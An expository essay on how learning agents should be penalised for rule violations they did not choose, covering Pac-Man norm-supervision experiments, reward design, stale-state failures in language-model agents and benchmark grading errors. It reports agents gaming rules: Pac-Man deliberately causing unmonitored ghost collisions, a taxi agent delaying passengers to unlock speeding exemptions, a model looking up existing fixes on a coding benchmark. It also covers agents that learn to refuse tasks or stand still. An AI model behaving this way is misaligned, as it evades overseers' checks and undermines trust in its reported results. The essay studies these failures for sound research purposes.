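When the supervisor finds no permitted action, it saves a report of the time, the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and the available actions. Researchers can feed the same position back into the supervisor to see which rules applied, then change a rule and try again. In one reported position, a scared ghost was directly east of Pac-Man and another was around the corner to the northwest. The supervisor rated going east, going west and stopping equally bad. After Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that Pac-Man must stand still if it does eat a ghost,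 the supervisor recommended only stopping.

This is a good way to revise rules, because nobody has to retrain the player or guess why it acted as it did. But the reports record positions where the supervisor found no permitted action, which is not the same as recording eaten ghosts:

| | Pac-Man eats a protected ghost | The ghost survives |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted action was available | Power-pellet collision, no report | Ordinary play, no report |
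| No permitted action was available | Forced violation, report | Lucky escape, report |

According to the 2021 paper, the reports revealed all four danger points. Neufeld later explained that the collision had produced no report, and that the missing report drew attention to it. The researchers could notice that a report was missing only because they were also counting eaten ghosts. An overseer who relied on the reports alone would have concluded that the vegetarian Pac-Man was complying perfectly.

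Counting eaten ghosts can also mislead. In one of the 2022 variants, eating a first ghost lifted the ban for the rest of the game. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts but broke the rule only 55 times. A useful log would record what happened, which rules were in force, and whether Pac-Man had a permitted alternative. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) proposes representing whether the agent or some external cause defeated a norm. In this variant, that would help distinguish a Pac-Man that triggered the exception by accident from one that sought it out.

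### When an accident becomes a habit

The collision was a surprise in 2021, but by 2023 Hatschka and colleagues could describe it in advance. The supervisor still cannot predict it unless somebody gives it more information about pellets. The designers know that collisions will happen but not in which games, just as the city knows that its short amber will catch about nine cars an hour but not which ones.

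Even a single collision can be predictable. In the original code, ghosts cannot turn back unless they reach a dead end. A ghost heading down a corridor towards a power pellet must therefore enter the pellet's cell unless there is a side turning. A supervisor with access to the ghost's direction as well as the pellet's position could often predict the collision one move ahead.

Neufeld found a stronger reason not to call the collision an accident. In a miniature version of the game with one ghost, a Pac-Man trained without the supervisor and then supervised won 46.6 per cent of its games and ate no ghosts in 1,000 games. Neufeld then had the supervisor remove forbidden moves during training as well. This Pac-Man won 80.5 per cent of its games, but it also ate 0.138 ghosts per game, or about one every seven games. The supervisor reported no violations. When Neufeld examined the games again,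 they showed that Pac-Man had learned to cause the collision, because it earned 200 points and no rule prevented it.

The event in the game was the same as before, but it no longer counts as an unchosen violation in any useful sense, because training had selected the behaviour for the reward it earned. Neither the 2021 nor the 2022 explanation fits a player that seeks out the collision, and logging each collision as bad luck would hide the pattern.

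Forbidding Pac-Man to enter the power pellet's cell solved the problem here with little loss of performance. Trained and tested under this ban, Pac-Man ate no ghosts and won 81.2 per cent of its games. In the larger maze, where it had learned to play before the ban existed, it won only 13.9 per cent. The mazes differ too much for an exact comparison, but the result weakens the excuse that designers must choose between tolerating a known accident and accepting a player that hardly ever wins.

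## What penalties for unchosen violations teach a learning agent

Pac-Man learned to cause the power-pellet collision because eating the ghost earned 200 points and carried no penalty. Adding a penalty could remove that incentive, but it would also punish Pac-Man for accidental collisions caused by where a ghost happened to step. Pac-Man may then learn to avoid power pellets or to stop moving.

### How a penalty reaches an earlier choice

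A reinforcement learning agent receives a number called the reward after each action. A penalty is a negative reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward, which requires credit assignment, the process of working out which earlier actions led to a reward or penalty.

Q-learning, a common training method, does this with an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate a little way towards

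r + γ × (the highest estimate in the next state)

where r is the reward just received. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose Pac-Man enters a corridor, gets trapped between two scared ghosts and receives a penalty for eating one. At first the agent lowers its value estimate only for the last move. Once every move from the trapped position has a low estimate, the agent also lowers its estimate for the move that led there, and over many games the reductions reach the move into the corridor. A penalty for a forced violation can therefore discourage the prior fault that led to it.

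With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, a penalty ten steps ahead counts for only 35 per cent of its size. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* therefore advises setting γ to 1 for violations in tasks that have an end, so that the penalty for a distant but inevitable violation keeps its full weight.

A delayed penalty can also prevent learning altogether. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues tried and failed to train a Pac-Man agent from screen images under two conflicting rules, one against eating ghosts and one requiring it to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. They blamed the delay between not eating a ghost and the penalty at 100 points, which made the two hard to connect when eating a ghost was penalized immediately.

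### Penalising the decision or the result

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) changed the supervisor so that it penalizes forbidden actions instead of filtering them out, a method called norm-guided reinforcement learning. Whenever Pac-Man picks an action, the theorem prover checks whether the rules forbid it in the current state. Pac-Man receives a fixed penalty only if the prover can prove that they do. The penalty is decision-based, because the prover does not check what happens after the action.

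The 2026 method uses normative restraining bolts. For each rule, the programmer writes down the condition that violates it, and software turns this into a small state machine that follows the game. The reward for a step is then

game reward − the penalties for all rules that the new state violates

This penalty is outcome-based, so it makes no difference whether Pac-Man could have foreseen the new state. The two designs disagree in several situations:

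| What happens | Decision-based penalty | Outcome-based penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man moves towards a scared ghost and eats it | Yes | Yes |
| Pac-Man makes the same move but the ghost turns away | Yes | No |
| Pac-Man eats a ghost in a power-pellet collision | No | Yes |
| Pac-Man is trapped and eats a ghost | Yes | Yes |

The decision-based design treats the first two rows alike, as one might want to treat the two drivers with neglected brakes. It also penalizes a trapped Pac-Man, since every available move is forbidden.

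The 2022 method does excuse an agent when one rule outranks another. Neufeld gives the example of a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child. The duty to speed outranks the duty not to, so the prover finds no forbidden action and the parent gets no penalty. That seems right if the emergency had an outside cause, but not if the agent's own actions created the conflict. The method cannot distinguish these cases.

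It also gives every forbidden action the same penalty, no matter how bad the action is. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) addressed this by counting how many rules each action violates, so that an agent that can't avoid breaking a rule can learn to prefer the action that breaks the fewest.

### The 2022 experiment

Neufeld used a 5 × 3 maze with one ghost, one power pellet and 11 food pellets. Each player trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. The norm-guided players kept separate estimates of future points and future penalties. One version took a weighted sum of the two, and the other used points only to choose among the actions with the lowest expected penalty. Both learned the same behaviour.

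Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty makes no difference when compliance comes first. The agent only compares expected penalties with each other, so multiplying them all by a thousand doesn't change their order.

The points for eating ghosts make the players hard to compare, so the last column removes them:

| Training | Supervisor on during tests? | Games won | Ghosts eaten | Average score | Score without ghosts |
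|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 68.5% | 851 | 441.7 | 271.5 |
| Norm-guided | No | 82.0% | 142 | 433.7 | 405.3 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 46.6% | 0 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Norm-guided | Yes | 86.3% | 1 | 448.2 | 448.0 |

The penalties seem to lower Pac-Man's score by eight points a game, but its score excluding ghost points rose by 134. It had stopped chasing ghosts and won more often.

Neufeld checked the one ghost in the last row and found that it was due to a power-pellet collision, which the penalty misses just as the supervisor does.

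The 142 ghosts in the second row were probably eaten through ordinary forbidden moves that Pac-Man had not yet learned to avoid. If most of them had been collisions, the supervisor would have let them through in the last row as well. *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schiehl, 2023) supports this explanation. Five neural-network players, trained for 19,000 games in the same maze and also with decision-based penalties, ate only six ghosts between them in 5,000 test games without a supervisor.

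In the larger maze with two ghosts, Neufeld's norm-guided Pac-Man ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games. Under supervision, an ordinary player ate 43 and a norm-guided player ate 21. Neufeld suggests that the penalties taught Pac-Man to stay out of some traps. Chance could easily explain the difference between 34 and 43, but it less easily explains the drop from 43 to 21.

### The 2026 experiment

Neufeld and colleagues used a 5 × 18 maze with two ghosts, two power pellets and 55 food pellets. They trained players with two standard deep-learning algorithms, DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. To set the penalty for eating a ghost, they tried 100 values between 50 and 5,000 and settled on 1,637 points. Each row below averages 20 separately trained players, with 10,000 test games each:

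| Player | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game | Average score | Score without ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no rule | 84.2% | 3.71 | 1,490 | 748 |
| DQN, vegan rule | 93.1% | 0.009 | 869 | 867 |
| PPO, no rule | 85.2% | 3.64 | 1,498 | 770 |
| PPO, vegan rule | 89.2% | 0.005 | 839 | 838 |

The penalties removed more than 99.7 per cent of the violations. The raw scores fell by over 600 points, entirely because the players lost ghost points. Excluding ghost points, the DQN player's score rose by 119 points and the PPO player's by 68. Most of that gain came from winning more often, since each extra win replaces a 500-point loss with a 500-point bonus.

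Penalising Pac-Man for violations caused by bad luck therefore did not stop it from acting here. But these results do not show that an outcome-based penalty works better than a decision-based one, because the two experiments used different mazes, algorithms and amounts of training, and neither trained the same player with both penalties.

### When a risky route is worth taking

Suppose a route brings a benefit g over a safe alternative and has a probability q of an accidental breach, and each breach brings a penalty c. With an outcome-based penalty, the route is worth g − cq on average. A well-trained agent abandons it when

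cq > g

or, put another way, when the chance of a breach exceeds g/c.

Pac-Man was penalised 1,637 points for eating a ghost but still earned 200 for it, so each breach lowered its score by 1,437. A shortcut that saves 20 steps, worth 20 points, is therefore worth taking only if the chance of eating a ghost is below about 1.4 per cent. If the penalty were under 200 points, eating a ghost would raise the score, and Pac-Man would look for chances to do it.

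A decision-based penalty is zero if nobody can prove the breach at the time the agent chooses. In that case, Pac-Man takes the shortcut at any level of risk, and the 200 points make a riskier shortcut more attractive.

It is sensible for an agent to abandon a route to avoid a penalty when the penalty matches the harm. Say a delivery robot saves €1 by using a narrow pavement, where it has a 1 in 500 chance of knocking over a display worth €200. The expected damage is 40 cents, so the robot should take the pavement. A penalty of €2,000 would raise the expected charge to €4, and the robot would take the longer route, wasting an average of 60 cents per trip. If the display were worth €2,000, the same detour would be sensible.

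The formula compares a risky option with a safe one. If every route carries the same risk, the penalty lowers the value of all of them equally, so it can affect whether the agent sets out but not which route it chooses.

If a rule has absolute priority, c is in effect infinite and no benefit can justify even a tiny q, which is why the 2026 paper's self-driving car stays in the garage. Similarly, in the larger maze, the version of Neufeld's Pac-Man that always put minimising penalties before other goals stayed at its starting point, where it could not break the rule. Its decision-based penalty excused simultaneous accidents, but it still did not move, because Pac-Man could get trapped and be penalised for it.

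Schiehl built a tiny maze that Pac-Man could not win, with a power pellet on either side of Pac-Man and a ghost beyond each pellet. Moving in either direction meant eating a pellet and then a ghost. Pac-Man stood still in every test and let the ghosts kill it. When Schiehl removed the option of standing still, Pac-Man went for the orange ghost, and the rules treated eating it as the lesser violation.

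The 2026 results include a similar pattern. Under the two conflicting rules, the DQN player that received game features rather than images won only 18 per cent of its games. In 41 per cent of games, it broke the rule requiring it to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, and it ate a ghost in at most 9 per cent. In at least half of its games, then, it neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points, so it broke neither rule but could not win.

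### Making the priorities less strict

To avoid paralysis, Neufeld and colleagues let a large improvement on a minor rule outweigh a small loss on a major one. They train many players with different penalties and pick the one with the highest overall score. Compliance with each rule runs from 0, for the most violations possible, to 1, for none. With two ranked rules,

overall score = b² × compliance with the major rule + b × compliance with the minor rule + share of the maximum game score

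A very large b restores the strict ranking, while a b close to 1 treats everything almost equally. They used 10.

Two of their players had a major rule to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points and a minor rule not to eat orange ghosts. The first broke the major rule in 4.8 per cent of games and ate 0.40 orange ghosts per game. The second broke the major rule in 7.8 per cent of games but ate only 0.05 orange ghosts per game. By the formula, the first player is better if b is above about 6, and the second if it is below. I would choose the second, but the mathematics doesn't require that, because somebody has to decide how many orange ghosts eaten count as equal to one breach of the major rule.

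*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* relaxes the ranking at each choice instead. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, and expected rewards of 10, 15 and 20. A strict agent picks the first. An agent with a tolerance of 0.3 picks the second for its higher reward. In a taxi simulation with a tolerance of one violation, the agent cut across a pavement to save time. The method's weakness is that the tolerance renews at each choice, so small violations can add up over a long journey.

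### Planning around the worst case

Adam and Eiter leave the trained policy alone and correct it during play. At each step, their program searches for the plan of up to k moves that has the lowest total of violations in the worst case, across every way the ghosts could move. Among equally good plans, it picks the one closest to what the agent learned. In their tests, they used a version that weighs the worst-case violations against the expected reward, so that the agent would not get stuck.

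In a large maze with four ghosts, an uncorrected Pac-Man ate 2.28 ghosts per game and won 81 per cent of the time. Planning one move ahead cut this to 0.09 ghosts but lowered the win rate to 78 per cent. Planning six moves ahead cut it to 0.03 and raised the win rate to 88 per cent, because looking further ahead helped Pac-Man avoid trouble. Each plan took 54 milliseconds or less on average.

Worst-case planning has a version of the garage problem. A ghost with a 1 per cent chance of stepping into Pac-Man's path counts as much as one that is certain to. Even when the planner weighs violations against reward, it rejects a risky move whenever c is greater than g, however small q is. Only the short horizon limits this, because the planner ignores dangers more than k moves away.

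Neufeld and colleagues compared their results with published results for emergency planning, which still ate 0.19 ghosts per game under the vegan rule, while their own players ate fewer than 0.01. But their players needed between 2.5 and 5 million training steps, and would need more training if the rule changed. Adam and Eiter offer emergency planning as a stopgap for when a rule changes. It can apply the new rule immediately, provided somebody has written a model of how the game works.

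### Penalties for what the agent cannot see

A decision-based penalty depends on the state at the time of the choice, which may include facts the agent cannot observe. Neufeld encountered this problem after giving Pac-Man permission to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. Pac-Man continued to avoid both, eating only 18 blue ghosts in 1,000 games. The prover had access to each ghost's colour, but Pac-Man's inputs included only the number of ghosts nearby. Because Pac-Man could not tell which ghosts brought a penalty, it learned to avoid them all.

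With separate inputs for the two colours, Pac-Man ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones, and its win rate rose from 91.7 to 94.4 per cent. The 2026 PPO player had a milder form of the same problem. It ate 0.73 blue ghosts per game when it was allowed to, compared with 1.82 for a player with no rules, and Neufeld and colleagues suspect it had trouble telling the ghosts apart.

These results matter for unforeseeable transitions because an agent penalized for something it cannot detect will treat every similar situation as dangerous. Giving the agent better information can solve this, but a larger penalty would only make it more timid.

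### Taking luck out of the reward

Even a penalty of the right size can be slow to learn from. If Pac-Man has a 1 per cent chance of a 1,637-point penalty in each game, the average penalty is about 16 points, but the penalty in any single game is either zero or 1,637. The agent needs many games to estimate the average.

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how many trials are enough to estimate an average to within ε, with at most a probability δ of a larger error:

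N = variance / (δε²)

For an error of at most 10 points with 95 per cent confidence, Pac-Man would need about 5,300 games.

They reduce the variance by removing any reward the agent cannot influence. Their example is a mobile phone network in which the agent adjusts the settings and loses reward for every customer with a slow connection. A big sports event will slow everyone down whatever the settings are. If the total reward is the sum of a part that depends only on such outside events and a part that the agent can affect, then

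total value = value of the outside part + value of the agent's part

The first term, the outside part, is the same for every policy, so removing it cannot change which policy has the highest total.

It usually speeds up learning, but not always. Dietterich and colleagues prove that their bound on the number of trials falls only if

variance of the outside part > −2 × covariance of the two parts

Suppose the outside part has a variance of 900, the agent's part has 100, and the two are unrelated. Removing the outside part cuts the variance from 1,000 to 100 and the number of trials needed by nine tenths. But if both parts have a variance of 100 and a covariance of −60, they partly cancel out, so the total variance is only 80 and removing the outside part raises it to 100. In experiments, the method made learning much faster on some problems but not on others.

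Under this method, Pac-Man would still be penalized for the collision. Pac-Man does not control the ghost's step, but the penalty also depends on where Pac-Man went, so it belongs to the part of the reward that the agent can affect. I think this is correct, since another route would have avoided the collision.

### Replaying the same luck

Counterfactual credit assignment goes further by estimating what would have happened if the agent had acted differently and its luck had been the same. For example, a courier robot might have a choice of two routes. It loses 100 points when it rains, which happens on half of all days, whichever route it takes. Route A is otherwise 5 points better than route B. If the robot compares a day on A with a different day on B, A may look 95 points worse, 5 points better or 105 points better. If it can replay the same day on both routes, A always comes out 5 points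 better.

The same comparison applies to violations. If the rain would have caused a breach on either route, the difference is zero and the robot receives no penalty. If only route A led to a breach, the robot receives the full penalty for that day, even if it could not have known. This would be a harsh judgment of a single day, but over many days the average penalty reflects how much more dangerous route A is, which is what the robot needs to learn.

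The replay must hold fixed only what the agent's action did not affect. If it also held fixed that Pac-Man ate a ghost, the penalty would appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out, so Pac-Man would learn nothing from it.

Outside a simulator such as a game, the designer can't replay a moment exactly and needs a model of what would have happened. Errors in that model become errors in the penalty. Waymo had the same difficulty when it simulated what its cars would have done if the test driver had not intervened.

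### Dividing a penalty among several agents

When several agents cause a breach together, the simplest approach is to give each the whole penalty. Each agent is then penalized for the others' mistakes as well as its own, which makes it hard for the agent to learn what it contributed. Mu and Najib's example of two cars on snow shows a problem with using their method of dividing responsibility in training, though the method otherwise looks like a good alternative.

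Suppose a crash means a loss of 100 points and neither car brakes. Their method assigns 64 points to car A1, 24 to A2 and 12 to the snow. If A1 had braked, the chance of a crash would have fallen from 1 to 0.2, reducing the expected loss by 80 points. Suppose also that A1 loses 70 points by braking, perhaps because it has an urgent delivery. Braking is still better overall, but A1 would lose 70 points to avoid a penalty of 64, so it learns to drive on.

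Penalizing each car for the full difference its own action made, with the other car's action held fixed, corrects this. A1 loses 80 points and A2 loses 40, a total of 120 for a crash that did 100 points of damage. That total would be absurd if a court were dividing a repair bill, but penalties in training need not add up to the damage, because nobody has to collect any money. A good training penalty can therefore differ from a fair share of the blame.

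### When the grader is wrong

All of these methods assume that the grader correctly decides whether a violation has occurred. Neufeld and colleagues warn that a system that has to recognise violations, for example from images, will sometimes punish an innocent agent or miss a real violation, and that these errors can slow training and produce a worse policy.

Some simple algebra shows which errors do the most damage. Let α be the chance of a false alarm when there is no breach, and β the chance of missing a real one. The expected penalty is then

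c × [α + q(1 − α − β)]

If α and β are the same for every action, the first term adds the same penalty to each. The second term shrinks the differences between actions but keeps the actions in the same order, as long as α + β is less than 1. With 5 per cent false alarms and 15 per cent misses, the agent behaves as if the penalty were 80 per cent of its intended size. The designer can correct for this by raising c, and the remaining noise averages out with more training.

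The constant expected penalty matters if the agent can decline to act. With a penalty of 100 points and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the agent loses 5 points on average even when the task is perfectly safe. If it would gain only 4 points from the task, it learns to refuse it.

Errors in the reward are worse when they depend on the agent's action. Developers often train language models with rewards from an automatic grader, such as a set of tests that runs the model's code. For example, one way of writing programs might be correct 90 per cent of the time, but the tests wrongly reject a fifth of the correct programs because of their unusual format, so it is rewarded only 72 per cent of the time. Another way might be correct only 60 per cent of the time but pass the tests 80 per cent of the time, because some of its wrong answers happen to satisfy them. Training will favour the second way,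 and will favour it more strongly the longer it continues. The model learns to fit faults in the tests that it did not choose, much as Pac-Man learned to fit the gap in its rules.

### Excusing too much

Excusing every accident, which the points above might seem to favour, leaves an agent with no reason to avoid places where accidents happen. The Pac-Man agent that ate a ghost every seven games was excused in this way.

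An agent can also learn to seek out the conditions that excuse a violation. In one of the taxi simulations in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, the rules let a taxi exceed the speed limit if it was running late with a passenger in the evening. Waiting without a passenger carried no penalty. The taxi learned to put off collecting its passenger until evening, when it could legally drive fast.

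One compromise is to penalise the agent for risk when it chooses a move. If a move has a known 2 per cent chance of causing a breach, the agent receives 2 per cent of the penalty whether or not the breach happens. The average penalty is the same as with an outcome-based penalty, so the agent avoids the same routes, but it learns faster because luck no longer affects the amount. This approach also resembles Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame, which depends on how much an action raised the probability of a bad outcome. The rule that kept Pac-Man away from dangerous parts of the maze was a crude version that used a single threshold instead of a probability.

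A penalty based on known risks works only if somebody knows the probability of a violation. In 2021, nobody had thought of the power-pellet collision, so such a penalty would have been zero. An outcome-based penalty would have applied the first time the collision happened. This is a good reason to penalise results while an agent is training in a simulator, where an undeserved penalty wrongs nobody and may reveal a danger its designers missed.

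## Software agents whose information goes out of date before they act

Software agents built on language models work on live customer accounts, web pages and shared code, where breaking a rule can cost money. They often take seconds or minutes to choose an action, while other people keep changing the account or page.

### Refunding the same kettle twice

A shop allows one refund per order. At 14:02:10 its agent reads a customer's account, which is at version 17 and shows an €80 payment for a faulty kettle and no refund. The customer's husband has also phoned the call centre about the kettle, and at 14:02:14 an employee there refunds the €80, which moves the account to version 18. At 14:02:18 the agent sends its own refund, so the shop has paid twice.

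Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes how a language-model agent can read a state in one step and rely on it in a later one, after somebody or something has changed it. Much of the research concerns attackers who exploit this gap, but it also occurs in ordinary business, where a colleague can change the state while both the colleague and the agent are following the policy.

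The agent cannot respond to a change that comes after its last check, so such a change is a simultaneous transition. The agent may still have some control over the time between checking and acting. If people change an open account at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance of a change within 8 seconds is 1 − e^(−8/600), or 1.3 per cent. If the agent reads the account, spends a minute on something else and then pays, the chance is 9.5 per cent. An agent that could easily have checked again before paying has taken an avoidable risk.

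Checking again before acting shortens the time in which an agent's information can go out of date, but does not eliminate it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) traces the problem in web browsing to the lack of an atomic check-and-act step, meaning one that nothing can interrupt. The browser treats the agent's clicks like anyone else's, so the agent cannot make a click conditional on the page staying the same.

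### Who can close the gap

| Remedy | In the refund example | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic transaction | The database checks for an earlier refund and records the new one in a single step | The database's owner |
| Version check | The refund goes through only if the account is still at version 17 | The database's owner, with the software that runs the agent |
| Lock | Nobody else can change the account until the agent has finished | The database's owner |
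| Checking again at execution | The agent rereads the account just before paying | The agent, or the software that runs it |
| Reversible action | The shop holds the payment for ten minutes and can cancel it | The shop or its payment service |

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested most of these remedies on a real database. They scripted 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting somebody a role, and had another program change the data just before the write. Some changes made the operation wrong and others were harmless.

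With no protection, 45.5 per cent of decisions led to unsafe writes. Checking again in a separate step did no better, because the change in this test was timed to fall between the second check and the write. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2 per cent of attempts with a second check were unsafe. Checking again is therefore well worth doing if the agent has no better tool, but it does not guarantee a safe write.

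Version checks prevented every unsafe write in the main tests, but they also blocked the operation in 80 per cent of the cases where the change was harmless. In the shop, a version check would stop the refund because a colleague had corrected the customer's postcode. Zheng and colleagues got better results by including the conditions in the write, in effect "pay only if there is no refund yet". This blocked none of the harmless cases and took 0.19 milliseconds, about as long as an unprotected write, so the shop could hardly use delay as an excuse for leaving the conditions out.

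Such conditions protect only against hazards their author thought of. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside the stated conditions, such as a new job starting to use a file that the agent was about to delete, the conditions stopped none of them. The supervisor in the Pac-Man experiments had the same weakness, because it had no information about power pellets.

It also matters whether the model or the surrounding software keeps track of the version number. Phi-4-mini, one of the small models, gave a different number from the one it had just read in 43.7 per cent of its proposals. Suppose the shop's agent reads 17 but writes 18. The colleague's refund then moves the account to version 18, the numbers match, and the second refund goes through. Relying on the models' numbers let unsafe writes through in 4.9 per cent of decisions, compared with none when the surrounding software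 kept the number. Developers who leave this task to the model are responsible for the resulting mistakes, because they could have prevented them.

Locks mostly shift the problem to someone else. If the agent locks the account first, the colleague has to wait, and then the colleague's refund needs checking instead. A lock that lasts a fraction of a millisecond causes no noticeable delay, but one held for a minute while a model processes the case would hold up the call centre.

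Some actions cannot be reversed. *Atomix* (2026) notes that software can restore an agent's memory to an earlier checkpoint but cannot unsend an email. *Cordon* (2026) therefore holds back external effects until the whole task has passed its checks. Under the definition in *Agentic Transaction* (2026), a task that fails its conditions must undo its effects or compensate for them. The shop, for example, might have to ask the customer to return €80.

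In the kettle case, the shop could have prevented the second refund by adding one condition to its database, while the agent could only have made it less likely. The refund is an unchosen violation by the agent, but the shop could have foreseen it if it knew that several people handle the same accounts. When an agent works through somebody else's website, such a condition may not be available. Its developer can limit it to actions that the website allows people to cancel, or have it ask a person before acting.

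### When several agents share the work

When agents write code together, one agent's edits can make another's information out of date. *Aegis OS* (2026) reports a test in which three agents started from the same file in an ordinary shared folder, and the last one to save overwrote the other two's edits. In ten further trials, two agents made conflicting changes to the same line. The shared folder produced no warnings, while a transaction system detected all ten conflicts.

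Warnings can come too late to help. In nine scripted scenarios, *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) found 13 conflicts with no coordination, 12 with warnings after the event, and none when a planner scheduled the work in advance. *AgentRoom* (2026) has agents claim a file before they edit it, and reports no conflicts in meaning between the edits in its main runs. Whoever assigns the tasks can set up advance scheduling or file claims, but an individual agent usually cannot see that another has opened the file.

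Some changes happen between an agent's jobs and leave no trace where it would look. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) gives the example of a phone number that passes to a different contact. An agent that remembers the number from last week may then send a payment to a stranger. Unlike Kilbride, who would have had to stand guard over his car, the agent could have looked the number up. Checking everything takes time and money, so a reasonable rule would require a fresh check before a payment but perhaps not before a reminder.

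### Agents in environments that do not wait

Most tests of software agents freeze the environment while the model thinks, but *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) keeps it running. Its agents use a simulated smartphone with a calendar, messages and other apps, and new events arrive as they work. One task is to ask colleagues who will order a cab, and to order one if nobody replies within three minutes.

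GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42.1 per cent, but completed none of the time-sensitive tasks. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting its thinking time, it completed 34.4 per cent of them. The models tested date from 2025 and current ones are much stronger, but the comparison still helps in assigning responsibility. Delay alone explains the failures on about a third of the time-sensitive tasks, and whoever chose the reasoning setting could have reduced that delay. GPT-5 would have failed the other two thirds even if its thinking had taken no time.

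In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) separated the causes more finely by running the same agent on the same task under three conditions. In "Paused", the screen waits for the agent. In "Replay", the agent sees the screen change, but an answer that was right at the start still counts as correct. In "Live", the action has to be right when it arrives.

One task was to click a moving balloon. An agent using the model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded every time in Paused and Replay. In Live, it always met the deadline but never succeeded, because it clicked where the balloon used to be. When software corrected the position just before the click, without making the agent any faster, its success rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent.

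An agent that restarts its reasoning from a new observation can do worse than one that acts on its original observation. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels a second, the original click always hit, but an agent that restarted its reasoning always missed because the balloon had moved on by the time it finished. Correcting the click's position took about a thousandth of a second, but this works only if the intended action is still right. In another task, a trading signal reversed, so the agent needed a new decision.

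Chen and Wang distinguish four timing failures, which point to different people:

| Failure | What happened | Where to look for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The evidence vanished before the agent observed it | How often the software looks at the screen |
| Stale | Newer evidence was available but the agent used the old | The agent and the software controlling it |
| Invalidated | The action was right when the agent committed to it and wrong on arrival | Delivery time, and possibly nobody |
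| Late | The action arrived after the deadline | The choice of model and computer |

The kettle refund was stale if the colleague's refund was already visible to the agent's software, and invalidated if the colleague's refund came too late for anything to stop the payment.

### What the agent does next

An agent that learns of a change is no longer excused for what it does afterwards. Zheng and colleagues blocked unsafe operations and measured how often the models retried them. The models retried 48.2 per cent of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given data that might be out of date. This fell to 26.6 per cent with current data, and to 1.6 per cent when the message named the condition that had failed. Whoever writes a vague message is largely at fault for the retries that follow, but an agent that retries after reading "this order already has a refund"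 has chosen to break the rule.

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on tasks such as travel bookings and customer returns. In some runs, the environment gave an unclear reply to the agent's first attempt to change something. Agents completed 67 of 180 runs when the change had gone through, about as many as with a normal reply, but only 14 when it had not. In 235 of the 310 runs with an unclear reply, the agent managed neither to look up the result nor to try again. The agent did not cause the unclear reply, but finding out whether the change had gone through was still part of its job.

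In a separate comparison, Zhu and colleagues corrected a piece of information partway through the task. Of 360 pairs of runs, 52 changed from success to failure and 20 from failure to success. The correction probably did more harm than good, but with only one run per condition, nobody can tell which of the 72 changes were due to chance.

### How an accident gets scored as misconduct

Suppose an agent reports that a flight costs €140. By the time a grader opens the page, the price is €165, so the report looks invented. Another agent runs a flaky test (it can pass or fail on the same code) and truthfully reports that it passed. The test fails when the grader runs it, so the agent appears to have lied. A third agent fixes a bug, a fourth saves an older copy of the file over the fix, and a reviewer has to decide whether the third agent falsely claimed to have fixed the bug or the fourth sabotaged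 the fix.

Sometimes the test itself gives the agent false information. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that when an agent in a medical benchmark asks to change a record, it receives a message saying the change was made, though no code performs it. An agent that repeats this to a doctor makes a false statement that it has good reason to believe.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and judged 15.3 per cent of the verdicts wrong. Graders had rejected good work in 10.7 per cent of the runs, and the task was broken in another 4.7 per cent. In AssistantBench, which uses the live web, 5 of 23 failures came from broken tasks, including one where the agent met an error on one search engine and a human-verification test on another. In WorkArena, which checks records in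 a business system, none of the 24 failure verdicts was judged wrong.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Some of its tests check for details that the instructions don't mention. Both audits show that an error rate well above 1 per cent is normal in a published benchmark, but they concern failure rather than misconduct, so they don't measure how often graders wrongly accuse an agent of breaking a rule.

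### How luck hides misconduct

Now suppose the shop refunds only returned goods, and the agent refunds the kettle without checking whether it has come back. Four seconds before the payment, the warehouse scans the returned kettle, so the account shows a valid refund. A grader that checks only the final state will pass the agent even though it ignored the rule.

Graders that look only at results also miss deliberate shortcuts. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, found that in 63 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor blocked such lookups, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. An audit that examines only failures, as Dong and colleagues' did, cannot find such cases. Evaluators who investigate only breaches will clear some innocent agents but miss those that acted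 wrongly and happened not to cause a breach, so their corrected misconduct rate will be too low.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose the environment causes breaches in 2 per cent of runs. One agent adds none of its own, and another adds 1 per cent, for a total of 3 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, using a test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, an evaluator needs about

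n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800

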